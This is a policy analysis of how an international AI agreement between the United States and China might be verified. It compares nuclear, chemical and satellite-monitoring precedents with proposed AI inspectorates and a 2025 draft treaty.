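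The accuser can also request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in the other state. Paragraph 9 requires the accuser to include the information behind its concern. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the point of entry. The Council can stop a request that it considers frivolous or abusive. The accuser may send an observer if the accused state agrees. The accused state must give enough access to establish the relevant facts, but it may protect unrelated secrets and propose other ways to show that it has complied.

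The inspectors' final report covers what they found and how far the host cooperated. Under paragraph 21, it goes to every member of the treaty. The Executive Council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to bear some of the cost. The Council can recommend action to the conference of all members.

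An American or Chinese intelligence agency would be more comfortable with the IAEA procedure, because the agency can pass on a tip quietly and let the staff look for independent evidence. The OPCW procedure exposes the accuser, which should discourage frivolous accusations but may also discourage sound ones. But it gives third states the inspectors' report itself, under deadlines that would have ended the Minuteman dispute in months rather than years if both sides had kept to them. It is doubtful that a great power would keep to them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to invoke challenge inspections even against a violator that merely has a great power as its patron.

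### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that bilateral exchanges will not be enough for AI. They propose a new organisation rather than extra duties for the IAEA. They would model it on the OPCW, especially in its dealings with industry, and add a permanent monitoring network like the one used to detect nuclear tests.

The proposed design has three layers. The first, a Global AI Monitoring Network, would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud-use patterns, along with telemetry (automatic readings from machines) that operators volunteer. The second is on-site inspection. Inspectors would visit a site when the network detected an anomaly or a member requested it, and would routinely visit the most important facilities. The third is a right of challenge, which unusual computing activity could trigger automatically.

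The network would give the inspectorate its own records, so it could check a tip instead of taking the accuser's word. But much of the data would come from the governments and companies under suspicion. A government that was breaking the agreement could falsify its grid data and would be unlikely to volunteer telemetry. Inspectors would have to make up for the false or missing data.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes what inspectors could do. They could assess a data centre's size, check its hardware against the rules, and work out how many chips a factory was producing. At an AI company they could interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code. To catch a prohibited training run inside a permitted data centre, they would probably also need chips that log their own activity. National inspectors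 could do all of this as well as international ones, so these methods show that inspection could be useful, but not who should carry it out.

The phrase "IAEA for AI" usually means something broader than an inspectorate. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research and share the benefits of AI as well as monitor compliance. It would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. The institutes would run the first joint tests, governments would agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would begin to monitor compliance and eventually try out data-centre inspections. To encourage countries to join, a companion agreement would let only those that followed the safeguards import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making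 AI chips have only one to three suppliers, whereas each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

This plan would work better on third states than on China. In 2024 the network it starts from consisted of the United States, the European Union and nine other countries, all American allies or close partners. Beijing could reasonably see the resulting agency as its rival's project. The offer of chips also matters less to China as it builds its own supply. The plan could still help a US–China agreement by making it harder for either power to move prohibited work to a third country. Belfield concedes that the approach becomes much less attractive if developers learn to train powerful models with less computation or to spread training over many sites.

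Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, also calls for a multilateral body that works somewhat like the IAEA, but he wants it to make open-weight models safer to use. He worries that limits on these models, which anyone can download and run, would leave poorer countries dependent on a few foreign cloud companies. These countries would have much more reason to join an agency that offered them access to technology than to pay for one that only inspected American and Chinese data centres.

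Krawec assesses which of 24 IAEA tools could work for AI, without taking a side on whether to create an agency. She rates a public database of news, research papers, patents and chip shipments as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without any government's consent. She gives a low feasibility rating to hardware inventories, in which operators would list every chip in a data centre, because no central body exists to demand them or keep them confidential. These inventories are the AI equivalent of the nuclear accounts the IAEA uses to check tips, so an AI agency would have to start without its most useful records.

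### Measuring, updating and staffing

Andersson Sundén and colleagues name several difficulties with their proposal. The hardest is that an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector checks whether a substance is present.

Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of being able to weigh the material they monitor. Their technical conclusion about a plant is a figure for material unaccounted for, which is the amount in the books minus the amount they measure. Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 60. The books should show 80. If inspectors measure 79, one kilogram is unaccounted for, and they compare that with the known error of their instruments. The IAEA also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, and of low-enriched uranium,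 which needs more work before it could be used in a bomb, within a year. Its target probability of detection is 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the material and the type of inspection.

An AI inspectorate could keep similar accounts for chips. Accounts of computation would be less reliable, because computation leaves no material to measure and, without trustworthy logs, a chip that has been idle looks much like one that has been working on a secret project. No comparable account exists for capability, so the inspectorate would probably have to count chips or computation and leave negotiators to decide how much is dangerous.

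Negotiators would then have to revise that decision often, and international organisations revise their rules slowly. The Additional Protocol came six years after the Gulf War, and in 2014, 55 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements still had no protocol in force. Even a change that gives inspectors no new powers can take a long time. In September 2012, IAEA members asked the agency to explain a new way of planning inspections around each state as a whole. The agency reported in August 2013, but members had more questions, and it produced a second report in August 2014 after six technical meetings. An AI threshold that took two years to explain would be out of date before anyone applied it. A treaty could let the inspectorate's staff change the threshold, but Washington and Beijing would then be accepting limits they had not negotiated.

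Staffing is also a problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and the pay of senior engineers working on the most advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors usually come from fields with few private employers, whereas AI companies would want to hire most competent AI inspectors. The OPCW also makes its staff leave after seven years. It already loses expertise this way, which weakens the claim that a standing body accumulates it.

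Higher pay could solve much of this. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, and Belfield expected single training runs to cost billions. But governments would have to tolerate international civil servants who earned about ten times as much as their colleagues at the IAEA. Borrowing engineers from companies or governments would be cheaper, but their employers would have an interest in the result. Under paragraph 9 of the IAEA's model agreement, a state can also object to any individual inspector, and the agency must then propose somebody else. It would be easy to object to an engineer who had worked for an American or Chinese AI company.

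### Keeping the secrets

Inspectors in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, who its customers are and what it does for the military. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to resist on-site inspections over privacy and sovereignty. The possible loss is also greater than at most factories, because a thief who copies a model's parameters has the finished product, while someone who has seen a chemical plant still has to build one.

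The IAEA protects confidential information mainly through paragraph 5 of the model agreement, which forbids the agency to publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organisation or person. Staff members may see such information only if their work requires it. By 2014 they also had to sign a confidentiality undertaking that still bound them after they left. The safeguards department by then ran a separate computer network, encrypted its portable devices and logged all activity on its systems. These precautions are sensible, but the agency's own description of them is weak evidence that they would keep out an American or Chinese intelligence service that wanted a rival's best AI model.

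Paragraph 5 also has an exception under which the agency may give the Board specific information about a state when it needs to do so to carry out the agreement. The Board is made up of governments, and the Statute reserves ten of its seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI agency with similar rules would have the United States and China on its board, and each could receive some of what inspectors learned about the other.

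An inspectorate would be safer if it collected less information. Paragraph 8 of the model agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises and have inspectors examine it there. AI inspectors could likewise read training records on a computer inside the data centre and leave with only a judgment on whether the run was within the limit. The other members would then have to accept that judgment without seeing the records behind it.

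## The case for combining the two

A combined arrangement would let the United States and China keep their own verification while sharing an international technical body with the other members. Neither power would have to rely on an inspectorate's judgment alone, and states without satellites would have more evidence of compliance than a joint assurance from the two governments.

A technical body also adds another chance to catch a violation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American intelligence would miss a secret Chinese project 40% of the time and the technical body would miss it 50% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss it only 20% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the technical body gets most of its leads from American intelligence, because the two would then tend to miss the same projects.

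### The 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed AI proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles and a commentary. The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the calculations that a chip performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit, so the draft would prohibit what companies were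 already doing routinely. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for it, but a milder limit could use the same institutions.

Article III creates two institutions, the Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body. The council starts with two members, the United States and China. It appoints the technical body's Director-General, can dismiss him or her, and sets the budget. Every challenge inspection needs its approval. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the technical body.

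The technical body keeps a register of chip clusters, coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to the technical rules. If delay would be dangerous, its Director-General can change a training limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both council members accept it. This process is far faster than the IAEA's process for revising its rules.

The United States and China would also do some of the inspecting themselves. Under Article IV, no monitored training run may start anywhere until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing. Sixteen H100s can reach the lower threshold in about a week, so a Brazilian university with a modest cluster could need permission from both governments.

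Article X, which covers information, requires parties to use their national technical means. It copies the ABM Treaty's ban on obstructing those means but omits the exemption for current construction practices, so an ordinary data-centre roof might count as concealment. A division of the technical body collects declarations, government intelligence and whistleblower reports. The draft relies heavily on government intelligence but does not generally oblige governments to supply it. The clearest duty is in Article IV, which requires a party to report any training run above the limits that it discovers.

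The technical body must then give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Scher and colleagues believe both governments will insist on verification based on their own analysis.

Each power would gain a great deal from this. American analysts would receive a register of the location, number and type of chips in every declared Chinese cluster, with serial numbers where available. China would have to update it at least every 90 days, and the analysts could compare it with satellite images and with export and sales records. Chinese analysts could do the same with the American register. Both would also see the data from every other member, including data on centres that one power might have used to hide work abroad. In return, each would have to expose its own data centres, although the draft allows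 less intrusive checks at military and other sensitive sites.

Other members would get access to AI chips, since the draft presumes approval for sales between members and refusal for sales to outsiders. They would pay nothing towards the regular budget, so poorer countries would have one less reason to stay out. Any member could formally question any other, including the two powers, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer, half as long as the OPCW allows. Members could also request a challenge inspection, and would attend a review conference every three years.

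However, they would have no vote on the council and no right to see the technical body's information. They would not even be entitled to reports on challenge inspections, which OPCW members receive. The council would give a complaining member whatever information it considered appropriate. The Director-General could share detailed test results with members or the public, but only if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

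The two powers could even rewrite the treaty without the others, because amendments take effect once the council agrees. A member that disliked the result could leave after twelve months' notice, but would first have to disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or put them under council-approved control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which borrows the draft's method of limiting computation, warns that a signatory is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. It recommends four months' notice.

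### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil, which once competed in nuclear technology, have combined bilateral and multilateral verification for more than thirty years. They began to inspect each other under a declaration of November 1990, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1991 they renounced nuclear explosives and founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). That December the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, which entered into force in March 1994.

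Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones, a practice that ABACC says keeps the results impartial. In 2009 Brazilians made 58 visits and Argentines made 60, according to the news agency IPS. In 2025 ABACC's 98 inspectors carried out 119 inspections, and 75 facilities were under its safeguards. Two Argentines and two Brazilians make up its governing commission, which ABACC says must inform both governments of any anomaly.

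In the system described so far, Argentina and Brazil inspect each other and share an office in Rio de Janeiro. The four-party agreement, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), adds the IAEA. ABACC compiles accounts from the plant operators' records, reports movements of nuclear material to the IAEA each month, and sends it the report of every inspection ABACC makes under the agreement. The IAEA checks these findings with its own measurements. To save work, the two agencies coordinate their visits and take samples together from the same randomly chosen items, but each must reach its own conclusion. A speaker in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* counted four levels of control (the plant operator, the national authority, ABACC and the IAEA) and called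 the system complicated but workable.

The IAEA's separate conclusion matters most to the neighbours. Mutual inspection protects Argentina and Brazil from each other, but Chile has to consider what both might do. If the two governments had agreed to overlook each other's violations, ABACC's commission would be unlikely to expose them, whereas the IAEA would still have its own measurements. ABACC also reports its conclusions periodically to OPANAL, the body that oversees the treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean (Marzo, 2025). American and Chinese leaders might likewise find it convenient to tolerate some of each other's cheating, or to raise a limit together when their companies wanted to train larger models, and a technical body that answered only to them would have trouble objecting.

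The Argentine–Brazilian system differs from the 2025 draft in a way that matters to other states. The bilateral agency sends inspection reports to the IAEA, which handles them under its usual confidentiality rules, whereas the draft requires the international body to give everything to the two powers. Argentina and Brazil also have no veto over the IAEA. They can take most disputes to arbitration, but not a finding by the IAEA's Board that the IAEA cannot verify that material has stayed out of weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that the IAEA would refer non-compliance to the UN Security Council, where neither country has a veto.

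Those differences also limit the value of the precedent. Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear weapons to protect, and they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. Even so, they obtained a military exception, which lets a government take material out of the ordinary procedures to fuel a submarine, under an arrangement that gives the IAEA no classified knowledge of the activity. The United States and China would have far more to exempt, since their armed forces and intelligence agencies use large data centres. They could still copy the order of events in South America, where mutual inspection started more than three years before the agreement with the IAEA took effect.

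### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States and Russia once came close to admitting international inspectors to some of their most secret nuclear material. After the Cold War, both had plutonium and highly enriched uranium that they no longer needed for weapons, and Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin had committed to letting the IAEA verify it. The responsible American and Russian ministers launched the Trilateral Initiative with the head of the IAEA in September 1996, according to the Acronym Institute's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative* (1997). The United States had offered the agency 12 tonnes of material in 1993, but could withdraw it at will. Material placed under the new system would stay under monitoring permanently.

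Ordinary IAEA measurements would have revealed how the weapons were made. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes four levels of ambition that the three parties considered in response, from accepting only unclassified material to following warheads from the moment they left their missiles. They settled on the second, in which inspectors would check plutonium in classified shapes without trying to establish whether it had come from warheads. Other states would have learned that a quantity of plutonium was no longer available for weapons, but not that Russia or the United States had dismantled a particular number of bombs.

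The specialists looked for an instrument that could take unrestricted measurements without picking up secrets, and found none. They decided to put sensitive instruments behind an "information barrier", which shows inspectors only whether an object passes or fails. The equipment would check whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether it held at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as in Russian and American weapons, and whether the plutonium's mass was above an agreed minimum. If the minimum were 2 kilograms (an invented figure), containers with 3 and 4 kilograms would both pass the mass test, so inspectors could not work out how much plutonium a warhead needed.

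Inspectors would have measured only a sample of the containers. The working group chose the sample size on the assumption that losing about 1% of the monitored stock could be strategically important. If ten containers in a store of 1,000 had been emptied, inspectors would have had to check about 260 at random for a 95% chance of picking at least one of the ten. At plants that turned the plutonium into reactor fuel, they would have monitored everything that crossed the perimeter, much as earlier inspectors did at Votkinsk, and gone inside once a year.

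By November 2001 the two governments were close to completing a model verification agreement and had largely settled the arrangements for storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. Rockwood, a researcher at Harvard's Belfer Center, says the parties had been negotiating the model agreement since 1999. In 2002 the joint working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. The parties then closed the initiative, and the IAEA never used the system on the material they had designed it for.

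Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative throughout, mainly blames politics. George W. Bush's administration rejected a disarmament programme that included the initiative, and President Vladimir Putin's government was less supportive than Yeltsin's had been. The new administrations decided, as Shea put it elsewhere, to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Although his six years of work on the initiative gave him some reason to think well of it, he also mentions technical disagreements that slowed it and practical issues that remained at the end. For example, all sides would have had to agree on designs for conversion plants, and nobody had begun to negotiate them.

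In 2000 Washington and Moscow also concluded a separate bilateral agreement to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium each, which took political attention away from the initiative. A different team of American officials negotiated it, and the IAEA heard about it only when the talks were nearly over. Two powers working through an international body can always go back to dealing with each other directly, and the body cannot hold them to the shared project.

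The technical work may still be useful. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the model agreement could be the basis for new agreements between the IAEA and nuclear-armed states. An AI version of the information barrier might report whether a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing the code. Both sides would have to trust the device, since the host would fear that it leaked secrets and the inspectors would fear that the host had rigged it to pass everything. Scher and colleagues place research on verification in the first of six possible stages, well before any limit on training. Starting early would leave less time for governments to lose interest while specialists worked out the details.

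### Rule by two states

One objection to the 2025 draft is that it would put two governments in charge of a technology that everyone uses. The draft allows a member, as a last resort, to take cyber or military action against a suspected developer of superintelligence, and the council reviews that action. Because the council acts by consensus, it could not penalise the United States or China for such an action without that country's agreement.

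Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects where power over AI already lies, and that no agreement would work without both countries. A small council can also change the rules quickly. They expect it to admit other influential states where necessary, and they leave its eventual membership to negotiation. They think nearly all countries would join a coalition led by the United States and China because of the benefits of membership, pressure from the two countries, and a better understanding of the danger.

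This explains well why Washington and Beijing might accept the draft, but other governments have less reason to accept it unless they already fear superintelligence as much as its drafters do. Enlarging the council would make it more legitimate but slower than promised, because every new member would have a veto. If each member independently blocked one proposal in ten, a council of two would adopt 81% of proposals, and a council of the Security Council's five permanent members would adopt 59%. The commentary compares the council to the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear safeguards, but that Board decides by majority vote.

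Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, is an especially awkward case. The commentary suggests Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it does for its nuclear plants under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. But the draft would give China a veto over the body that monitored Taiwan's chip factories, which it does not have over the IAEA.

A design closer to the South American one would let the two powers run their own verification however they chose, while a wider board supervised the technical body. The board could decide by majority, and the technical body's staff could publish a conclusion that neither power liked. Both powers would give up control that the draft lets them keep. Trump's opposition to global regulation suggests that the United States, at least, would currently refuse.

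### Tips that go straight to the accused

The rule on unfiltered sharing could also deprive the technical body of tips. Suppose that Japanese intelligence learned of a hidden Chinese data centre from an engineer who had helped build it. If Japan told the technical body, the body would have to pass the tip to China, whose security services might identify the engineer from the details. Japan would be wiser to tell only the United States. The Americans would have the same problem, because anything they gave the body about China would also reach Beijing. A government with no close ally might keep quiet. The body would therefore tend to receive the tips that governments valued least, except for tips about third countries, which neither power would have a reason to suppress.

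Scher and colleagues do not directly answer this objection. Their commentary says that the division collecting information must convince intelligence services that the risk to their methods is minimal, and the draft tells it to protect state secrets. Neither provision explains how the division could protect a Japanese source from China while giving China everything.

Whistleblowers face the same contradiction. The draft promises them asylum and anonymous channels, and lets the technical body disclose their identities only when strictly necessary. That promise would cover a Chinese engineer who reported a secret training run under her own name, but the rule that the body withholds nothing from China would also cover her report. The draft does not specify which rule prevails. Leaving out her name would protect her only if the report's contents did not identify her, and in a small secret project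 they probably would.

The commentary itself mentions a possible remedy, though for a different purpose. Intelligence services that share information commonly observe a "third party rule", under which the recipient may not pass it on without the originator's permission. The technical body could apply that rule to tips and still send both powers all its declarations, sensor readings and inspection results. Its staff could then look for independent evidence to put to the accused, as the IAEA does when it is given a foreign photograph. The drawback is that each power would know the body held accusations it could not see, and would have to trust the staff to handle them fairly.

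## Whether the side with weaker intelligence can rely on the arrangement

Every design described so far lets each power use its own intelligence. If a government finds nothing suspicious for a year, that is reassuring only if its intelligence is good enough that it would probably have detected a violation. It is uncertain which government would be better at detecting a secret AI project in the other's territory, but they are unlikely to be equally good at it. The weaker one would have to decide whether to stay in the agreement when it could barely check the other's compliance.

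### An illustrative example

In an example with invented numbers, two powers, A and B, each initially think the other is 20% likely to cheat. Over a year, A would have an 80% chance of detecting cheating by B, and B would have a 30% chance of detecting cheating by A. Neither ever raises a false alarm, and after a year neither has detected anything.

If each side starts with a 20% suspicion that the other is cheating, A might catch 80% of violations while B, the side with weaker intelligence, catches only 30%. After a year in which neither side catches a violation, A's suspicion falls to 4.8% (4 cheats among the 84 cases left out of 100), but B's falls only to 14.9% (14 among 94). In general, if p is the initial suspicion and m is the chance of missing a violation, the remaining suspicion is pm / (pm + 1 − p).

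Suppose the two sides add routine inspections of both countries, which have a 60% chance of detecting cheating whether or not intelligence detects it. The figures then fall to 2.0% for A and 6.5% for B.

| What each side has to go on after a quiet year | A's estimate that B is cheating | B's estimate that A is cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own intelligence | 4.8% | 14.9% |
| Its own intelligence and routine inspections | 2.0% | 6.5% |
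| Its own intelligence and an inspectorate that acts only on the two parties' tips | 4.8% | 14.9% |

After the inspections, B is still about three times as worried as A that its rival is cheating, because inspections reduce both sides' worry by roughly the same proportion. But B only needs to be confident enough to stay in the agreement, even if it is less confident than A. With the payoffs used earlier (a gain of 1 if both sides comply, a loss of 4 if the rival secretly cheats), the agreement is worth 0.76 to A and 0.26 to B after a quiet year without inspections. Inspections raise these values to 0.90 and 0.67, so B gains more from them.

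B could also wait. If any cheating by A continued from year to year and B had an independent 30% chance of catching it each year, B would need five years without a detection to bring its estimate of the chance that A was cheating below 4.8%, the level A reached about B in one year. A five-year wait might be acceptable for missile silos, but not for AI.

The example probably makes B's position look better than it is. A government that knows its rival will catch it only 30% of the time has more reason to cheat, so B should start out more suspicious. If B initially saw a 30% chance of cheating, a year without detecting any would lower that only to 23%, still above the 20% level at which the agreement stops being worth keeping.

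An inspectorate that acts only on the parties' tips does not narrow the gap. A tip about A has to come from B, and B detects only six of the 20 cases of cheating. Inspectors could confirm those six, but they would not investigate the other 14. Third states might supply some of the missing tips. If they had an independent 20% chance of detecting A's cheating and always reported it, the probability that A was cheating when no one had detected it would fall to 12.3%. But if A were the United States, many of the governments with the best intelligence would be its allies, and they might not report what they found.

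Such an inspectorate would also make B look worse than A. Both cheat equally often in the example, but the inspectors would confirm 16 violations by B for every six by A, so other members might reasonably conclude that B was less honest. The example leaves out vaguer suspicions. Inspectors could turn some of B's into firm evidence, but A would probably have more of them to offer.

### How the Cold War treaties coped

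The United States and the Soviet Union also had unequal means of monitoring each other. American satellites were generally better, but the Soviet Union was a closed society that published very little about its weapons. Soviet analysts, by contrast, could read American defence budgets, congressional hearings and trade magazines. Even the weak points of American intelligence were partly public. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) sets out which parts of the former Soviet arsenal the United States could count with near certainty and which it could not.

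Openness might help China in the same way, because American companies, courts and legislators disclose a good deal about AI. It would help much less with a secret training run, which need not appear in any budget or newspaper. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that states can see roughly how much each other invests in chips and power, but cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computing without cooperation. If so, both powers may be in B's position. The arrangement would then be fair, but each side would still be at 14.9% after a quiet year.

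The Soviet Union did not accept satellite monitoring while only the United States could do it. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. Dorn (1987), in *Peacekeeping Satellites*, recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called this a "bald espionage plot", and that Soviet diplomats later campaigned at the United Nations against spy satellites. In September 1963 a Soviet delegate left the usual objections out of a speech. By then the Soviet Union apparently had its own satellites, since Khrushchev had offered that July to show the Belgian foreign minister some of their photographs. Dorn also mentions another possible reason for the change, that some Soviet leaders had come to see how much their secrecy alarmed Washington. The timing still suggests that it is hard to persuade a government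 with little monitoring capability to accept a system in which each side does its own monitoring.

Gaps in knowledge also mattered less because each side had thousands of warheads. In the 1970s the United States considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it could confidently detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. A few hidden missiles were not militarily significant. The Reagan administration thought this standard too lax and wanted to detect lesser violations as well, since the Soviet Union might gain politically by cheating at will. In practice, the Congressional Research Service adds, the two standards looked much alike. B could likewise tolerate more doubt if secret cheating did it less harm. If B lost 1 rather than 4 from secret cheating, the agreement would be worth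 keeping as long as B thought the chance of cheating was below 50%. Secret cheating on an AI agreement may do more harm than a few hidden missiles did, because a secret project that opened up a large lead could leave the other side too little time to respond.

Low suspicion can also make up for poor intelligence. In 1992 the head of American intelligence said that his analysts could "neither confirm nor refute" Soviet figures for undeployed missiles. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was nevertheless confident about monitoring START overall, largely because the Soviet Union had collapsed and its successors seemed unable or unwilling to cheat on a large scale. It added that the same gaps would have worried it much more if the Soviet Union had survived. In the example, if B began with a suspicion of 5%, a quiet year would lower it to 3.6%, below A's 4.8%, but Washington and Beijing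 are unlikely to begin with so little suspicion.

### Exchanging missile-test data

A missile on a test flight broadcasts measurements of its performance, known as telemetry, to its engineers. A foreign government that records the broadcast can work out the missile's launch weight, how long the engines burned and how often it manoeuvred to release a warhead, but it needs a receiver in the right place. When the United States lost its listening posts in Iran in 1979, the Carter administration planned to replace them with U-2 aircraft flying from Pakistan, according to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (1979). Soviet engineers were meanwhile perfecting a way to recover test data on tape, a method that the draft of SALT II did not specifically forbid.

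SALT II banned the coding of telemetry where this would impede verification, but let the side testing the missile decide which data the ban covered. START, in 1991, instead required each side to broadcast all the measurements from nearly every test flight, without codes or jamming, and then hand over recordings. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a copy of the US government's explanation, the testing side had 50 days after a flight to supply the tapes, a description of how to decode them, and a profile of the missile's acceleration. It also had to let the other side acquire suitable playback equipment. A government that received a poor tape had 45 days to complain, and the other side then had 30 days to explain the problem or provide a better copy. If that failed, the complaint could go to the treaty's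 joint commission.

These telemetry rules gave each side the same kind of data whether or not it had listening posts. They helped the United States too, although it was very good at interception. *Telemetry Signal Parameters*, a declassified November 1990 memo from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, rated collection from Soviet tests as adequate but not robust and recommended exchanging tapes to improve it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence credited the rules with much of its confidence that the United States could tell how many warheads a type of missile had released in tests.

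A side with weaker intelligence would have had more trouble telling whether the tapes were genuine. START allowed some warheads to store data during re-entry, when radio signals could not get through, but required them to broadcast measurements before and after where possible. The other side could compare the broadcast with the tape only if it had its own receiver.

Russia later objected that a full exchange of telemetry under equal rules would reveal far more about its missile programme than about America's, because during the New START negotiations it was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones. The two governments agreed to exchange data from an equal number of launches, at most five a year each, and dropped the general ban on coding. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, said that the United States did not need telemetry to verify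 the treaty, which no longer limited the weight that missiles could carry. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, complained that the parties had agreed on only one exchange a year and that Russia would probably choose tests of ageing missiles.

An exchange of records from AI training runs could have the same result. If both countries disclosed every large run, the one training more new models would reveal more. If each could choose a few runs to disclose, it would choose the least interesting ones.

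### Open Skies

By the time Eisenhower's idea became the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, it had expanded to include most of NATO and several former members of the Warsaw Pact. The treaty took effect in 2002 and let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's whole territory at about three days' notice. Each country had to accept a yearly quota of flights. Members did not need evidence or suspicion to request a flight, so a country with poor intelligence had the same right to look as one with good intelligence.

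The treaty also limited how much better one member's pictures could be than another's. Every member could use the same types of sensor, and the cameras could resolve objects no smaller than about 30 centimetres, which is enough to distinguish a tank from a lorry. The observed country had its own personnel on the flight and received a copy of the pictures, and any other member could buy one. A government without a suitable aircraft could use another country's or join an ally's flight. Since the pictures were not secret, members could discuss them without revealing what a spy satellite could do.

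Members of the Open Skies Treaty flew more than 1,500 missions, and small European countries obtained pictures of Russian territory that they could not have taken from space. The United States benefited much less because its satellites took better pictures. It left in November 2020, although its European allies had urged it to stay, and accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's border and of using the pictures to plan attacks on infrastructure. Russia left a year later. The treaty narrowed the intelligence gap between members, but the member with the best satellites had the least to lose by leaving, and the others could not replace what it contributed.

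The Open Skies Treaty had a consultative commission in Vienna but no international inspectors. Governments flew the missions and interpreted the pictures themselves. A US–China version could work the same way, with each power flying over the other. However, aircraft, like satellites, could not detect what a data centre's chips were computing.

### France's satellite agency

In May 1978, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France proposed a more ambitious remedy at the first UN special session on disarmament, an International Satellite Monitoring Agency. Only two countries then had extensive experience with observation satellites, and the agency would put the technology at the service of all the others (French Government, 1978).

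The agency would have started with a centre for processing images supplied by the countries that had satellites, then built ground stations linked directly to those satellites, and eventually acquired satellites of its own. Parties to an existing treaty could have used its services if they all agreed. A government that suspected a violation could also have asked the agency to investigate, but the agency would have needed the suspected country's consent.

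Under the early version of the agency, the United States and the Soviet Union would have chosen which images to hand over, so it would have had the same weakness as an inspectorate that relies on tips. Spain pointed this out in its reply to a UN consultation, published in the United Nations' *Verificación de los acuerdos de desarme y fortalecimiento de la seguridad internacional* (1979). Spain argued that the agency would be fully effective only when it could launch satellites and receive, process and interpret the images on its own.

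Most governments liked the idea anyway. Austria replied that almost no country could observe the nuclear weapons that threatened it, and that this was a main cause of distrust towards the countries that had them. It also thought that independent evidence might stop a great power from starting a war over a misreading of its own intelligence. Dorn reports that the Netherlands hoped the agency would serve countries that could not launch satellites. In 1978 the General Assembly voted 121 to none for a preliminary study, with 18 abstentions from the Soviet bloc and the United States.

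The American reply, also printed by the United Nations, is the best case against the agency. Washington argued that the agency would be paralysed if members had to agree unanimously. If they voted, many governments would refuse to let a majority decide matters so close to their security. A vote might also contradict what the parties to a treaty had concluded from their own evidence, which would damage public trust in arms control. Analysts can rarely interpret a satellite image properly without other intelligence, which the agency would not have. It might buy expensive satellites that proved unsuitable for future treaties, and the total cost might equal the UN budget. Washington also doubted that governments would hand over raw images, since these could show a cheating state how to avoid detection. It concluded that the parties to an agreement could verify it best themselves.

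Moscow instead objected to monitoring that was not tied to an actual disarmament measure and said that the agency's legal status was unclear. Cuba, the only government besides the United States to disapprove in the consultation, feared interference in countries' internal affairs. In December 1982 the assembly voted 126 to 9, with 11 abstentions, to ask for a report on practical arrangements (UN General Assembly, *Monitoring of international disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security*, 1982). This time the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States abstained. According to Dorn, the assembly did not formally consider the proposal after 1983.

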